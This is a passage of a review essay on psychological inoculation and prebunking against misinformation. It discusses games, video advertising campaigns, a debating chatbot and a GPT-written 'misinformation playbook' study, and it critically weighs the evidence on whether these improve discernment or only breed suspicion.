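van der Linden and colleagues kept the warning, the weakened attack and the refutation. They described the refutation as a process "called 'refutational pre-emption' or 'prebunking'", so at this point the new word still named one of McGuire's ingredients. What they changed was the aim. Participants did well if their estimates ended close to the true figure, whether or not they had started there.

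### From the claim to the trick

A refutation of the Oregon petition doesn't help against the next false claim, so someone has to write a new refutation each time. The general inoculation of 2017 suggested a way around this because it described a tactic that many groups use and hardly mentioned the petition's contents.

John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker built an inoculation on this idea in the same year. One of the techniques they studied was false balance, in which a news report gives a few dissenters as much space as the great majority of experts. Readers can conclude that the experts are evenly divided even if every sentence in the report is accurate, so a defence has to explain how the format misleads. Misinformation about the expert consensus on climate change lowered people's estimates of that consensus, which reduced their support for climate policy. Explaining the misleading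 technique in advance reduced this influence and made people's acceptance of the misinformation depend less on their political outlook.

Technique-based inoculation depends on much broader transfer than McGuire claimed. Even his refutational-different attacks concerned the same belief as the defence. Someone who learns about false balance from an article on climate change is supposed to notice it in an article on vaccines or any other subject. However, inoculation theory is less able to explain this kind of transfer. Learning a technique doesn't threaten any particular belief, so it doesn't motivate people to look for reasons to support one. If the treatment works, it probably works like education, by giving people a category they can apply to new cases.

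The best-known treatment of this kind is the online game *Bad News*, which Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden evaluated in 2019. The player acts as a fake-news producer and gains followers by using techniques such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, note that the game concentrates on political misinformation in short posts like those on Twitter. About 15,000 players judged a set of posts before and after the game, and they were better at spotting the misleading ones afterwards. The evaluation had no group that took the test twice without playing, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the questions or from players guessing which answers the game's makers wanted.

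McGuire had some students write refutations themselves, whereas players of *Bad News* write the attacks. The game keeps the weakened attack, in the form of obviously exaggerated fake news, but replaces the refutation with an understanding of how the manipulation works. It leaves out the belief to be defended and the later attack on that belief.

### Prebunking as advertising

A game reaches only people who choose to play it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and three colleagues, 2022) tested five short videos that could run as advertisements. They covered emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and attacks on a person's character. In six randomised experiments with a total of 6,464 participants, people who watched a video became better at recognising the technique it covered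 and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes the seventh study, a field trial on YouTube. The researchers bought advertising space and showed the videos to Americans who followed political news. Within 24 hours, users answered a multiple-choice question through a polling tool that advertisers use to find out whether a campaign has made an impression. They had to identify the manipulation technique their video had explained. On average, the share of correct answers was about 5 to 10 per cent higher among users who had seen a video than among those who had not.

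The effect is small, but the test was hard in that these users had not volunteered for an experiment and the video had interrupted something else they wanted to watch. It was otherwise easy, since the quiz came within a day and covered only the technique in the video. The quiz did not measure whether users believed false claims or would share them. Google, whose Jigsaw unit works on prebunking, has since shown these and similar videos to hundreds of millions of people.

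In February 2025 van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues repeated the idea on Instagram, where people scroll quickly past most of what they see. Their 19-second video about emotional manipulation used the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as a weakened example. The video ran as an advertisement and reached 375,597 users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom.

Between one and ten days later, a poll in the users' feed asked them which technique an invented news headline used. Instagram allows only one question with two answers, which here were fearmongering (the correct answer) and false dilemma. There were 806 responses, half from people who had watched the video and half from a control group. Among those who had watched it, 59.55 per cent chose correctly, compared with 38.21 per cent of the control group, a difference of about 21 percentage points (95 per cent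 confidence interval 14.6 to 28.0).

Random guessing would have produced 50 per cent. The control group did worse than that, so the wrong answer must have seemed more plausible to many of them, and the treated group did only about ten points better than chance. The question also matched the video so closely that a user who remembered only that the video was about fear could pick the right answer without examining the headline. Because the poll contained no honest headline, it cannot show whether the video made people more accurate or just more inclined to call headlines manipulative.

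A second problem with the 21 points is who counted as treated. Instagram does not let researchers assign users at random, so they put users who gave April, July or October as their birth month in the control group. This is a sensible substitute, since birth month probably has little to do with how well people recognise manipulation. But the researchers polled only the treated users who had watched at least half of the video, and applied no such filter to the control group. Someone who watches ten seconds of an advertisement about manipulation may be more interested in the subject, or more patient with questions about it, than someone who scrolls past. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues acknowledge this and call their design close to a "best case" estimate.

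About 12 per cent of the users the campaign reached watched half the video. If those users gained 21 points and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain across the whole audience was about two and a half points. That average is more relevant than the 21-point gain to someone deciding whether to pay for such a campaign, although the price was also low, at $8.25 per thousand times the advertisement appeared.

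The researchers ran the poll again in July, five months after the video. In the treated group 66.39 per cent answered correctly, against 43.98 per cent in the control group, so the difference was still about 22 points. This is surprising, because inoculation effects usually fade. But the follow-up used a new sample from the same two pools of users, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had answered both times. It drew 432 responses from the control group and only 244 from the treated group, and the treated users who responded after five months may have been the ones who remembered the video best. The control group had also improved by almost six points since the first poll.

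One measure, clicks on a link below the poll to more information about inoculation, did not depend on the quiz. Treated users clicked on the link 0.31 per cent of the times it appeared, compared with 0.11 per cent for the control group. The difference in interest is real, but it could equally have existed before the video, since the treated users had already shown that they would watch one.

A technique-based video also depends on the assumption that the technique is a sign of something wrong. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues treat the appeal to emotion as a fallacy by definition, but they admit that a message can be emotional without being fallacious. They mention climate change, a serious threat that some communicators describe in exaggerated and frightening terms. A user who has learned to distrust fear might dismiss an accurate warning along with the headline about yoga. McGuire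 did not face this problem in the same form, because he told people which claim to reject.

The Instagram campaign kept the warning and the weakened example from the original treatment, but replaced the refutation with a short explanation of the trick. It did not try to protect a particular belief, expose people to a persuasive attack or measure what they believed. Its poll measured whether people could name a technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues found in their 2022 experiments that people who recognise a technique also tend to trust misleading posts less, but the Instagram researchers had no way to check this.

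### A chatbot that plays the opponent

The most recent variant returns to defending one belief at a time. Szabó and colleagues built a chatbot called Forty to inoculate the people who talk to it. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model now well behind the strongest systems. Forty first takes the wrong side on a question, such as whether daily brushing damages the teeth, then prompts the user to find evidence against its claims. It usually refuses to supply the answers. When one participant asked for sources, Forty replied that searching for them herself would make her better able to deal with misinformation on her own.

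This is close to the active defence, in which McGuire's students wrote their own refutations and mostly had little to say. Szabó and colleagues wanted to find out whether a conversation could make refuting easier. They used McGuire's 15-point scale and chose widely shared beliefs on four topics: exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and the protection of nature. Each participant talked to the chatbot about one topic, wrote refutations of four misconceptions about another, read a supportive defence on a third and had no treatment for the fourth. Immediately afterwards, they read a five-paragraph attack that misused citations to look authoritative. The analysis covered 61 people.

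After the attack, certainty fell by an average of 2.18 points without a treatment, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the chatbot. The chatbot therefore appears to have prevented more than three-quarters of the loss. Its difference from no treatment was statistically significant (p = .001), but its differences from reading and writing were not.

Other analyses in the same paper are much less favourable. How easily people gave up a belief varied widely by topic, and beliefs about dental hygiene held up best. When Szabó and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between topics and between people, the chatbot reduced the loss of belief by only 0.32 points compared with no treatment, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .393). Reading the supportive essay reduced it slightly more, by 0.45 points, but that could also be chance.

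The averages are also inconsistent. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot conversation and fell by 0.50 during the attack, which should leave a net loss of about a quarter of a point, but the reported loss from start to finish is 1.35 points. The researchers removed outliers before their analysis. If they did this separately for each measure, the averages describe slightly different groups of people. That would explain the discrepancy, but it would also mean that the 0.50 figure depends on whose answers they left out. The supportive essay had the smallest loss from start to finish, at 0.54 points, though no two treatments differed reliably. Researchers would need a larger study with a delay before the attack to show that the chatbot protects people at all.

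The conversations suggest what went wrong. Most participants disagreed with Forty's false claims at once, so the claims posed little threat to their beliefs. One participant complained that Forty "seemed to change its position", and another reported losing a little confidence in the belief. Szabó and colleagues think the chatbot's two jobs conflicted, because users found it hard to feel threatened by an opponent that was plainly trying to help them. They suggest using two chatbots, one to attack the belief and another to help the user defend it.

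## Does prebunking make people more accurate or only more suspicious?

Someone who calls every headline manipulative will catch every manipulative headline, so the Instagram poll, which included no honest headlines, could not measure accuracy. Many of the studies that made prebunking popular have a milder version of this problem, because they asked people about honest items but based their conclusions mainly on the false ones. In 2023 two psychologists reanalysed the best-known of these studies with a method that separates ability from suspicion, and researchers have argued about the result ever since.

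### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker will miss none but raise many false alarms, while one who reports only unmistakable blips will raise few false alarms but miss some aircraft. The two may see equally well, so the theory uses two numbers to describe a judge. Discernment (also called discrimination) is the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart, and response bias is the readiness to give one answer rather than the other.

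If false headlines are the signal, a hit is a false headline that the reader flags as false, and a false alarm is a true headline flagged as false. Signal detection theory assumes that every headline gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of falseness. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for false headlines centred higher than the curve for true ones. The reader flags any headline whose impression exceeds some cut-off. Discernment is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A more suspicious reader has a lower cut-off, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but does not change discernment.

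Nobody can observe the curves, but we can work back to them from the two rates. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Similarly, z(0.7) is about 0.524 and z(0.3) about −0.524. Discernment, written d′, and bias, written c, are then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

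c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means that the reader flags true and false items at the same rate. With false items as the signal, a c of zero means that the reader leans neither way, and a negative c means that the reader leans towards calling items false.

Imagine a treatment after which people flag more of everything, in a test with equal numbers of true and false items:

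| | False items flagged | True items flagged | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| After | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% |

Before the treatment, d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05. Afterwards it is z(0.85) − z(0.5), or about 1.04, so discernment has not improved. People now catch 15 percentage points more of the falsehoods, which a researcher who looked only at the false items would report as a success. But they give fewer correct answers overall because they now reject half of the true items.

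The sign of c depends on which class we treat as the signal. If we treat true items as the signal instead, the hit rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 30 to 15. The same change then gives a c of +0.52, while d′ stays as it was. This causes some confusion because several researchers take true news as the signal and describe more suspicious answers as more "conservative".

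### The games reanalysed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, collected five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. The papers provided eight groups that had played one of the games and five control groups that had played Tetris or no game, 17,867 people in all. Everyone rated news items on a seven-point scale of reliability or manipulativeness before and after the game or control condition.

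Some of the original papers included little about the true items. For example, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) concluded in *Good News about Bad News* that playing the game significantly improved people's ability to spot misinformation techniques, based on ratings of 18 fake headlines. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, Basol and colleagues also collected ratings of true headlines but did not report them.

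A seven-point scale allows a better measure than d′, which is reliable only if the two bell curves are equally wide. The researcher treats each rating in turn as the cut-off and plots the resulting hit rates against the false-alarm rates. The line through these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUC, measures discernment. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For bias, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used an index that runs from −1, for people who call everything true, to +1, for people who call everything false.

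Four of the experiments had both a game group and a Tetris group:

| Experiment | Group | AUC before → after | Bias before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2020 | Game | .73 → .75 | .07 → .24 |
| | Tetris | .70 → .71 | .03 → .07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first | Game | .88 → .88 | −.16 → .14 |
| | Tetris | .87 → .86 | −.21 → −.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second | Game | .74 → .77 | .05 → .20 |
| | Tetris | .71 → .71 | −.01 → .03 |
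| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | Game | .86 → .89 | .05 → .21 |
| | Tetris | .84 → .86 | .08 → .11 |

Where the researchers tested people several times afterwards, "after" is the average of those tests. In every experiment the players became clearly more suspicious (see the bias column), and the Tetris groups changed much less. Discernment hardly changed in either group.

With all 13 groups pooled, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 among controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .606). Bias rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, a significant difference (p = .012). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games teach people only to distrust news in general, not to tell true from false.

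The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. A difference that is not significant may still be real, and the reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the games' advantage in discernment. In each of the four experiments in the table, people who played the games also gained slightly more than the Tetris group. The reanalysis rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

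It also exposed a fault in a common measure of discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Suppose people flag 40 per cent of false items and 10 per cent of true ones, then become more suspicious and flag 60 and 22 per cent. The gap widens from 30 points to 38, which looks like better discernment, but d′ is about 1.03 both times. The ROC curve is bowed, so the two rates change by different amounts as people move along it. Suspicion alone can therefore produce a large drop in belief in fake news and a small drop for real news, a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as proof of skill.

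One large study, the first evaluation of *Bad News*, did show better discernment even in the reanalysis. Among 13,564 usable participants, the AUC rose from .88 to .91. But the test contained only two true items, both about widely reported events that players were so sure of that they were unlikely to change their ratings. The three fake items were made up, so players could be uncertain about them. A game that makes people more suspicious in general will mostly lower their ratings of uncertain items. Here those were all fake, so general suspicion could also have raised the AUC.

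A game about fake news may make people distrust real news by reminding them that a lot of people lie. Players may also learn from the test itself. In one experiment 18 of the 21 headlines were fake, and a participant who notices this has good reason to flag more of them. This cannot explain the *Go Viral!* result, because that test had equal numbers of real and fake items. A third possibility, and the most damaging to technique-based inoculation, is that players correctly recognise emotional or polarising language but also find it in honest journalism, where it is common. Signal detection cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a lower cut-off and a shift in how people perceive all news produce the same hit and false-alarm rates.

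### The reply

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concluded that inoculation improves discernment, the ability to tell credible from false information. Only 12 of those studies, from five articles, measured discernment, and 35 of the 42 tested people immediately after the treatment.

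In *Re-examining the bad news game*, the critics Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) suggest that the results conflict because Lu and colleagues included many treatments that were not games, which may work better than games. In the studies that both analyses covered, Lu and colleagues also found mostly lower credibility ratings for real news, as the critics would expect.

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) answered the critics by applying their own framework to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. One co-author, Sander van der Linden, had helped to evaluate *Bad News*. They reported that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news and did not make them more uniformly sceptical.

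The two analyses are easier to reconcile on discernment than their conclusions suggest, because a small real improvement could easily go undetected in 13 groups but be detected reliably in 33 experiments. The difference in the amount of data does not explain their disagreement about bias, because the critics found a clear shift towards suspicion and Simchon and colleagues found none. The mix of studies might explain it, since the 2023 reanalysis covered only games and some of those tests contained six fake headlines for each true one, but nobody has shown that it does.

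Stafford thinks the new analysis should move people back towards believing that inoculation works, as it did him. He hesitates because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines with clear but unrealistic signs of fakery, adding more of them does not remove it, and the large total is weaker evidence than it appears.

Evidence from outside the group is mixed. In 2022 Iyengar and colleagues tested *Bad News* on 1,002 people in India and found an unusually large gain in discernment of about 0.45 standard deviations. However, they had no control group, and they used one set of headlines before the game and another after it, always in the same order, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian nationals and swapped the two sets for half of them. The average AUC was .73 before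 the game and .72 after. Even the people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so the order does not fully explain the earlier result. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations but not a much smaller one, and each test had only two true headlines, so every participant's score was a rough estimate.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) tested for suspicion in another way, by dividing its test statements into four types, true or false and for or against climate action. People who had received an inoculation about accuracy were slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delay, by about 0.11 standard deviations, and no different on the other three types. If they had only become more suspicious, they would also have rejected more of the true statements. This supports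 the defenders, although the effect is tiny and the analysis was exploratory.

### Spotting a trick and judging a claim

Part of the dispute is about the purpose of the test items. In most of the game studies, the researchers wrote the "misinformation" themselves. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, explain that they and others chose posts mainly for using a manipulation technique and only secondarily for being false, and that some might contain some truth. On that view, a player is right to give an emotional but accurate post a lower rating, which the critics count as a mistake.

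In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested people's ability to spot manipulation separately from their ability to tell true from false. In five studies with 7,286 online participants, they used headlines based on real true and false stories and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative, regardless of whether it was true. An inoculation video about emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, as earlier studies had found, but not better at telling true headlines from false ones.

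Pennycook and colleagues then combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a short intervention that draws attention to whether things are true. Together, the two improved discernment by raising belief in true headlines. The researchers do not present this as a refutation of inoculation, and two of them, Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky, had taken part in the 2022 study of the YouTube videos. But their findings limit what a campaign can claim when its only evidence is that viewers can name a technique.

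Critics and defenders of prebunking now both score true items as well as false ones, and both report discernment and bias separately. They also agree that practice can improve a treatment. The critics recommend training in which people judge many examples and learn whether they were right. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others have added feedback exercises of this kind to *Bad News*, and Seabrooke and colleagues list the results in ROC terms. In an experiment with 2,558 people, players who also did the exercises improved by 0.06 standard deviations. Those who only played the game did not improve and became more suspicious. A later experiment produced a gain of 0.19. The critics call such effects negligible, while the defenders emphasise that they are real. The two sides still disagree about whether the games help at all without the exercises, and whether gains of this size are worth having.

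### The misinformation playbook

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach the techniques used in misinformation without making people distrust true claims. In their first experiment, a language model answered as 50 simulated US adults, with profiles based on real people's survey answers. They used GPT-4o-mini and then repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small models by current standards. Their second experiment, the only one that provides evidence about people, tested 749 real US adults recruited online in July 2026.

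The playbook summarises the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted them into 48 strategies, which the team arranged in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of claims. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3 per cent of the claims true, so we cannot tell from these percentages whether honest news uses these appeals less often.

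The human participants read one of five briefings:

- nothing;
- an accuracy prompt;
- the playbook, with three practice claims and feedback;
- a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false;
- the playbook and the reminder together, which Guo and colleagues call the full briefing.

Each person then rated how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims, on a seven-point scale. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. This gap was 0.23 points larger with the full briefing than with no briefing, which was not a significant difference (0.15 standard deviations, p = .39). The AUC, which avoids the weakness of a difference in averages, rose from about 76 to 80 per cent, but this was a secondary test that only just reached significance (p = .047).

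Encouragingly, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics that people said they had not known about, against 0.04 for familiar topics. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance and think that people fall back on signs of persuasion when they lack facts. However, participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected their answers. More people also dropped out of the playbook groups than the others (15 per cent against 8), and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

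The evidence on cynicism is better. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, while the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points. Apparently, teaching people about manipulation doesn't have to make them distrust everything. It is less clear whether the reminder is responsible, since people who read the playbook without it did not lose belief in true claims either.

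Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The two sets were similar in length, but a briefing could help readers notice how a language model writes falsehoods, which is a useful skill but different from judging truth. Guo and colleagues accept that, for now, their result applies only to AI-generated misinformation.

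The simulated adults responded far more strongly than the real ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the human figure. Testing the briefing only on simulated adults would have greatly overestimated its effect on real people.

### From ratings to belief and sharing

A headline rating is a limited guide to what someone believes. In the game studies, people rated posts as reliable or manipulative. A reader can find a post manipulative and still believe it, or have no view on whether a post is true and call it unreliable because it has no source.

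Laboratory tests also contain far more falsehood than most people's news does, which makes suspicion look less harmful than it is. If the treated group from the worked example judged 100 items, 5 of them false, then before the treatment they would on average catch 3.5 of the false items and wrongly reject 28.5 of the true ones. Afterwards they would catch 4.25 and wrongly reject 47.5, so they would catch less than one more false item and reject 19 more true ones. Some wrong rejections matter more than others, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that disbelieving the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G masts cause the disease. Guo and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that people doubt true news more than they believe false news, so extra suspicion is less useful than it would be if people were generally gullible.

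A person could score well in a discernment test and still share as much misinformation as before. In an interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook explains that people who share misinformation are often thinking about whether it is important or will make them look good, rather than whether it is true. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand combined 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that accuracy prompts improved the quality of the news people shared. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an accuracy prompt had no measurable effect on how people judged claims. The two results are compatible because people who are already rating how believable a claim is don't need a reminder to think about it, and nobody asks for a rating in a social media feed.

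There is little direct evidence on whether inoculation changes sharing. Of the 42 studies that Lu and colleagues pooled, only eight measured whether people became more selective in what they would share, and those eight came from two articles. Like most research on the subject, these studies measured what participants intended to share, not what they actually posted.

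## Why does inoculation work in people, and why does it fade?

Most of the studies described so far measured whether inoculated people resisted an attack, which reveals little about what happened in those people between the treatment and the attack. Suppose a student reads a refutation and, a week later, is unmoved by a hostile article. She may have felt uneasy about her belief and spent the week thinking of replies. She may just remember what she read. Or she may have learned to recognise a certain kind of bad argument. Psychologists have defended all three explanations, and each leads to different advice. If unease produces the resistance, a campaign should alarm people. If memory does, the campaign should remind them, and if a learned skill does, it should let them practise.

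### What the pooled studies show

John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) pooled 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than untreated people, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.43, which means the average inoculated person was more resistant than about two-thirds of untreated people. They also resisted better than people who read a supportive message, with a *d* of 0.22. Cohen's *d* is twice the *f* that Fransen and colleagues used in their replication.

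In the replication, inoculation's advantage over no treatment was an *f* of 0.21, which converts to a *d* of 0.42, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. Its advantage over supportive messages converts to 0.52, more than twice the meta-analysis's figure. This second advantage may be larger because the replication used truisms, whereas much of the later research concerned disputed topics, where McGuire expected supportive messages to do better.

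Banas and Rains also compared the studies with one another to test more specific predictions. They found no significant difference between refutational-same and refutational-different defences, which fits the claim that protection spreads to new arguments. Contrary to other predictions, resistance did not increase with the amount of threat people felt, or with involvement, meaning how much the issue matters to a person. McGuire had reported that resistance to new arguments rises and then falls as the delay before the attack grows, but Banas and Rains did not find this pattern. Such comparisons are fairly weak, because studies with different delays also differ in topic, audience and message, which can hide a real pattern.

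### Does threat do the work?

The result for threat was awkward because specialists had treated threat as the core of the theory. Compton and Pfau wrote in 2005 that "inoculation is impossible without threat". Yet Compton points out that researchers did not measure threat consistently until the late 1980s. He takes the meta-analysis as a sign that people need to feel enough threat to start defending a belief, but that more threat beyond that point adds nothing.

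In decades of research, inoculation messages have also never produced more than moderate threat, so little is known about the effects of high threat. In 2010, Pfau and colleagues tried to produce more with a warning that stressed how severe and personally important the coming attack would be. People became more certain of their attitudes, but they did not feel more threatened than people who had read an ordinary warning. In 2016, Richards, Banas and Magid found a possible drawback of stronger warnings. Inoculation can reduce reactance, the resentment people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom, but versions with enhanced threat were less likely to do so.

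It is hard to test whether inoculation needs a minimum level of threat, because the test requires a refutation that causes none. A refutation has to mention the argument it answers, and that alone can alarm the reader. Compton and Ivanov found in 2012 that the forewarning and the refutation each produce threat. When a message contains both, most of the threat comes from the forewarning.

Examples of threat without resistance are easier to find. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) describes an attempt to use inoculation messages to protect people's New Year's resolutions against temptation. The messages produced threat, as measured by the usual questionnaire, but did not strengthen people's attitudes to their resolutions, their confidence or their intention to keep them. So threat, or at least the kind that the usual questionnaire detects, is not enough to produce resistance.

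Perhaps the questionnaire measures the wrong kind of threat. Most researchers used a scale from 1978 that comes close to measuring fear. In 2017 Banas and Richards argued that McGuire's theory instead requires a motivation to defend the belief. Anxiety about an attack doesn't always lead people to prepare replies, and people can prepare them while calm. Banas and Richards compared the old scale with a new measure of this motivation in an experiment that used propaganda for conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Inoculation raised scores on the new measure more reliably than on the old one. The new scores were also less closely related to fear and better predicted who would resist the propaganda. Researchers now call the kind of threat measured by the old scale apprehensive threat and the kind measured by the new one motivational threat.

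This restores support for part of the classic account, but the new measure also has a weakness. A typical item asks people how far they agree that thinking about misinformation on a topic motivates them to resist it. Agreeing is close to saying that one will resist, so it is not surprising that the answers predict resistance. The measure would be more convincing if researchers could raise motivation alone and show that resistance increased as a result.

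### Does counterarguing carry the effect?

In the classic account, inoculation motivates people to come up with their own arguments. Papageorgis and McGuire could not confirm this in 1961, when their inoculated students wrote only slightly more arguments than the others. Later evidence is somewhat better. Pfau and colleagues found in 2006 that inoculation messages led people to think more about the issue. In a 2015 study by Bobi Ivanov and others, people who felt more threatened also talked about the issue more often and with more people. The researchers had expected people to seek reassurance in these conversations but found no evidence that they did. Ivanov's group had found earlier that threat and anger both lead people to talk, and that talking strengthens their resistance.

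These results show that inoculation prompts people to think and talk, but not that counterarguments cause the resistance. People who care about a topic will probably think about it more, discuss it more and hold their views more firmly, even if their arguments make no difference. Experimenters could get closer to an answer by inoculating people and then keeping some of them too busy to think of counterarguments. If those people were still protected, counterarguing could not be the main cause.

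The account has a further gap for people who do not hold the protected belief. Ivanov, Rains and colleagues first reported an experiment in which inoculation also worked on such people. They examined the roles of threat and counterarguing in that experiment only later, in *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation*.

### The memory account

Another explanation is that inoculation changes the associative network an attitude belongs to, a set of linked ideas and feelings that tend to bring one another to mind. Pfau and colleagues investigated this possibility in 2005. For example, a reader who learns about the Oregon petition's fake signatures may link the two, so that seeing the petition again reminds her of the objection. On this view, she resists for as long as the link is strong enough, whether or not she feels threatened.

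If so, people should find an attack easier to resist when it resembles the treatment, because it will be a better reminder of the treatment. Consistent with this, research reviewed by Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, suggests that inoculation can work better when the treatment and the attack match in emotional tone. The memory account also implies that protection should fade as memories do, quickly at first and then more slowly, and that reminders should restore it.

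Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, set out to compare this account with the classic one. They described three models. In one, threat and motivation determine how long inoculation lasts. In another, memory does. The third combines them, so that motivated people learn the material better and memory then carries the protection. Their five experiments, with 11,759 American participants in total, tested a text, a game and a video:

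- The text was the refutation of the Oregon petition from the 2017 climate experiment, on the same page as the statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree. The outcome was people's estimate of that percentage after they had read the petition.
- The game was *Bad News*, and the outcome was how reliable people found misleading posts.
- The video, which lasted 30 seconds in its short version, explained how emotional language can manipulate people. The outcome was how well they could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

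The researchers tested people immediately, after about nine days and after about 29 days. For the text and the game, each inoculated person took the test at only one of these points, because Maertens and others found in 2021 that repeated testing itself sustains the effect. Some people also received a booster after about nine days. The table gives the advantage over the control group as Cohen's *d*. The video figures come from the last and most complete of the three video experiments.

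| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 (same text again) |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant (shorter game) |
| Video | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 (same video), 0.26 (threat), 0.44 (memory) |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days and about another 14 per cent of the original effect over the next three weeks. The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days, but the groups averaged only 135 people, well below the planned 220. A Bayesian analysis did not clearly favour either an effect or no effect, so the game may have kept a small effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

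Maertens and colleagues say in their discussion that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks, but in the experiment in the table it lasted 29 days without a booster. Differences in testing probably explain the discrepancy. Everyone in the experiment in the table judged posts immediately after the video and again at the end, whereas in the first video experiment different people took the test at each point. Maertens and colleagues treat the early test as a kind of booster, which fits the well-known finding that people remember material better after answering questions about it.

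### Memory or motivation?

To find out what explained lasting resistance, Maertens and colleagues tested people's recall of the treatment and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. The recall test had 12 questions. One question about the video asked which example it had used, such as changing "serious accident" to "horrific accident" in a headline.

The text experiment provides the clearest evidence against the classic account. After 29 days, people who had read the text still resisted the petition better than the control group and remembered more, but they were no more motivated (p = .73). A lasting difference in motivation therefore can't explain their remaining protection. Motivation may still have mattered earlier, by affecting how closely people read the text.

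Maertens and colleagues also fitted structural equation models, which estimate the strength of links between variables that researchers specify in advance. For the text, both memory and motivation were linked to resistance. For the game, only memory was directly linked to resistance, while motivation was linked to memory. For the video, memory and motivation together accounted for the whole effect. Memory was the strongest predictor in all three formats, and the researchers concluded that the model combining memory and motivation fits best, with motivation playing a minor part.

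This conclusion depends on correlations, because nobody can assign people at random to remember a text. Someone who reads carefully will score well on the recall test and probably also judge the petition or the posts more carefully. The recall score also partly reflects whether a person received the treatment, since the control group never saw the tested material. The text experiment was a favourable setting for memory, because treated people had read the correct answer, 97 per cent, and needed to remember only that number. They ended at 92, up from 85, so they had learned something as well as resisted an attack.

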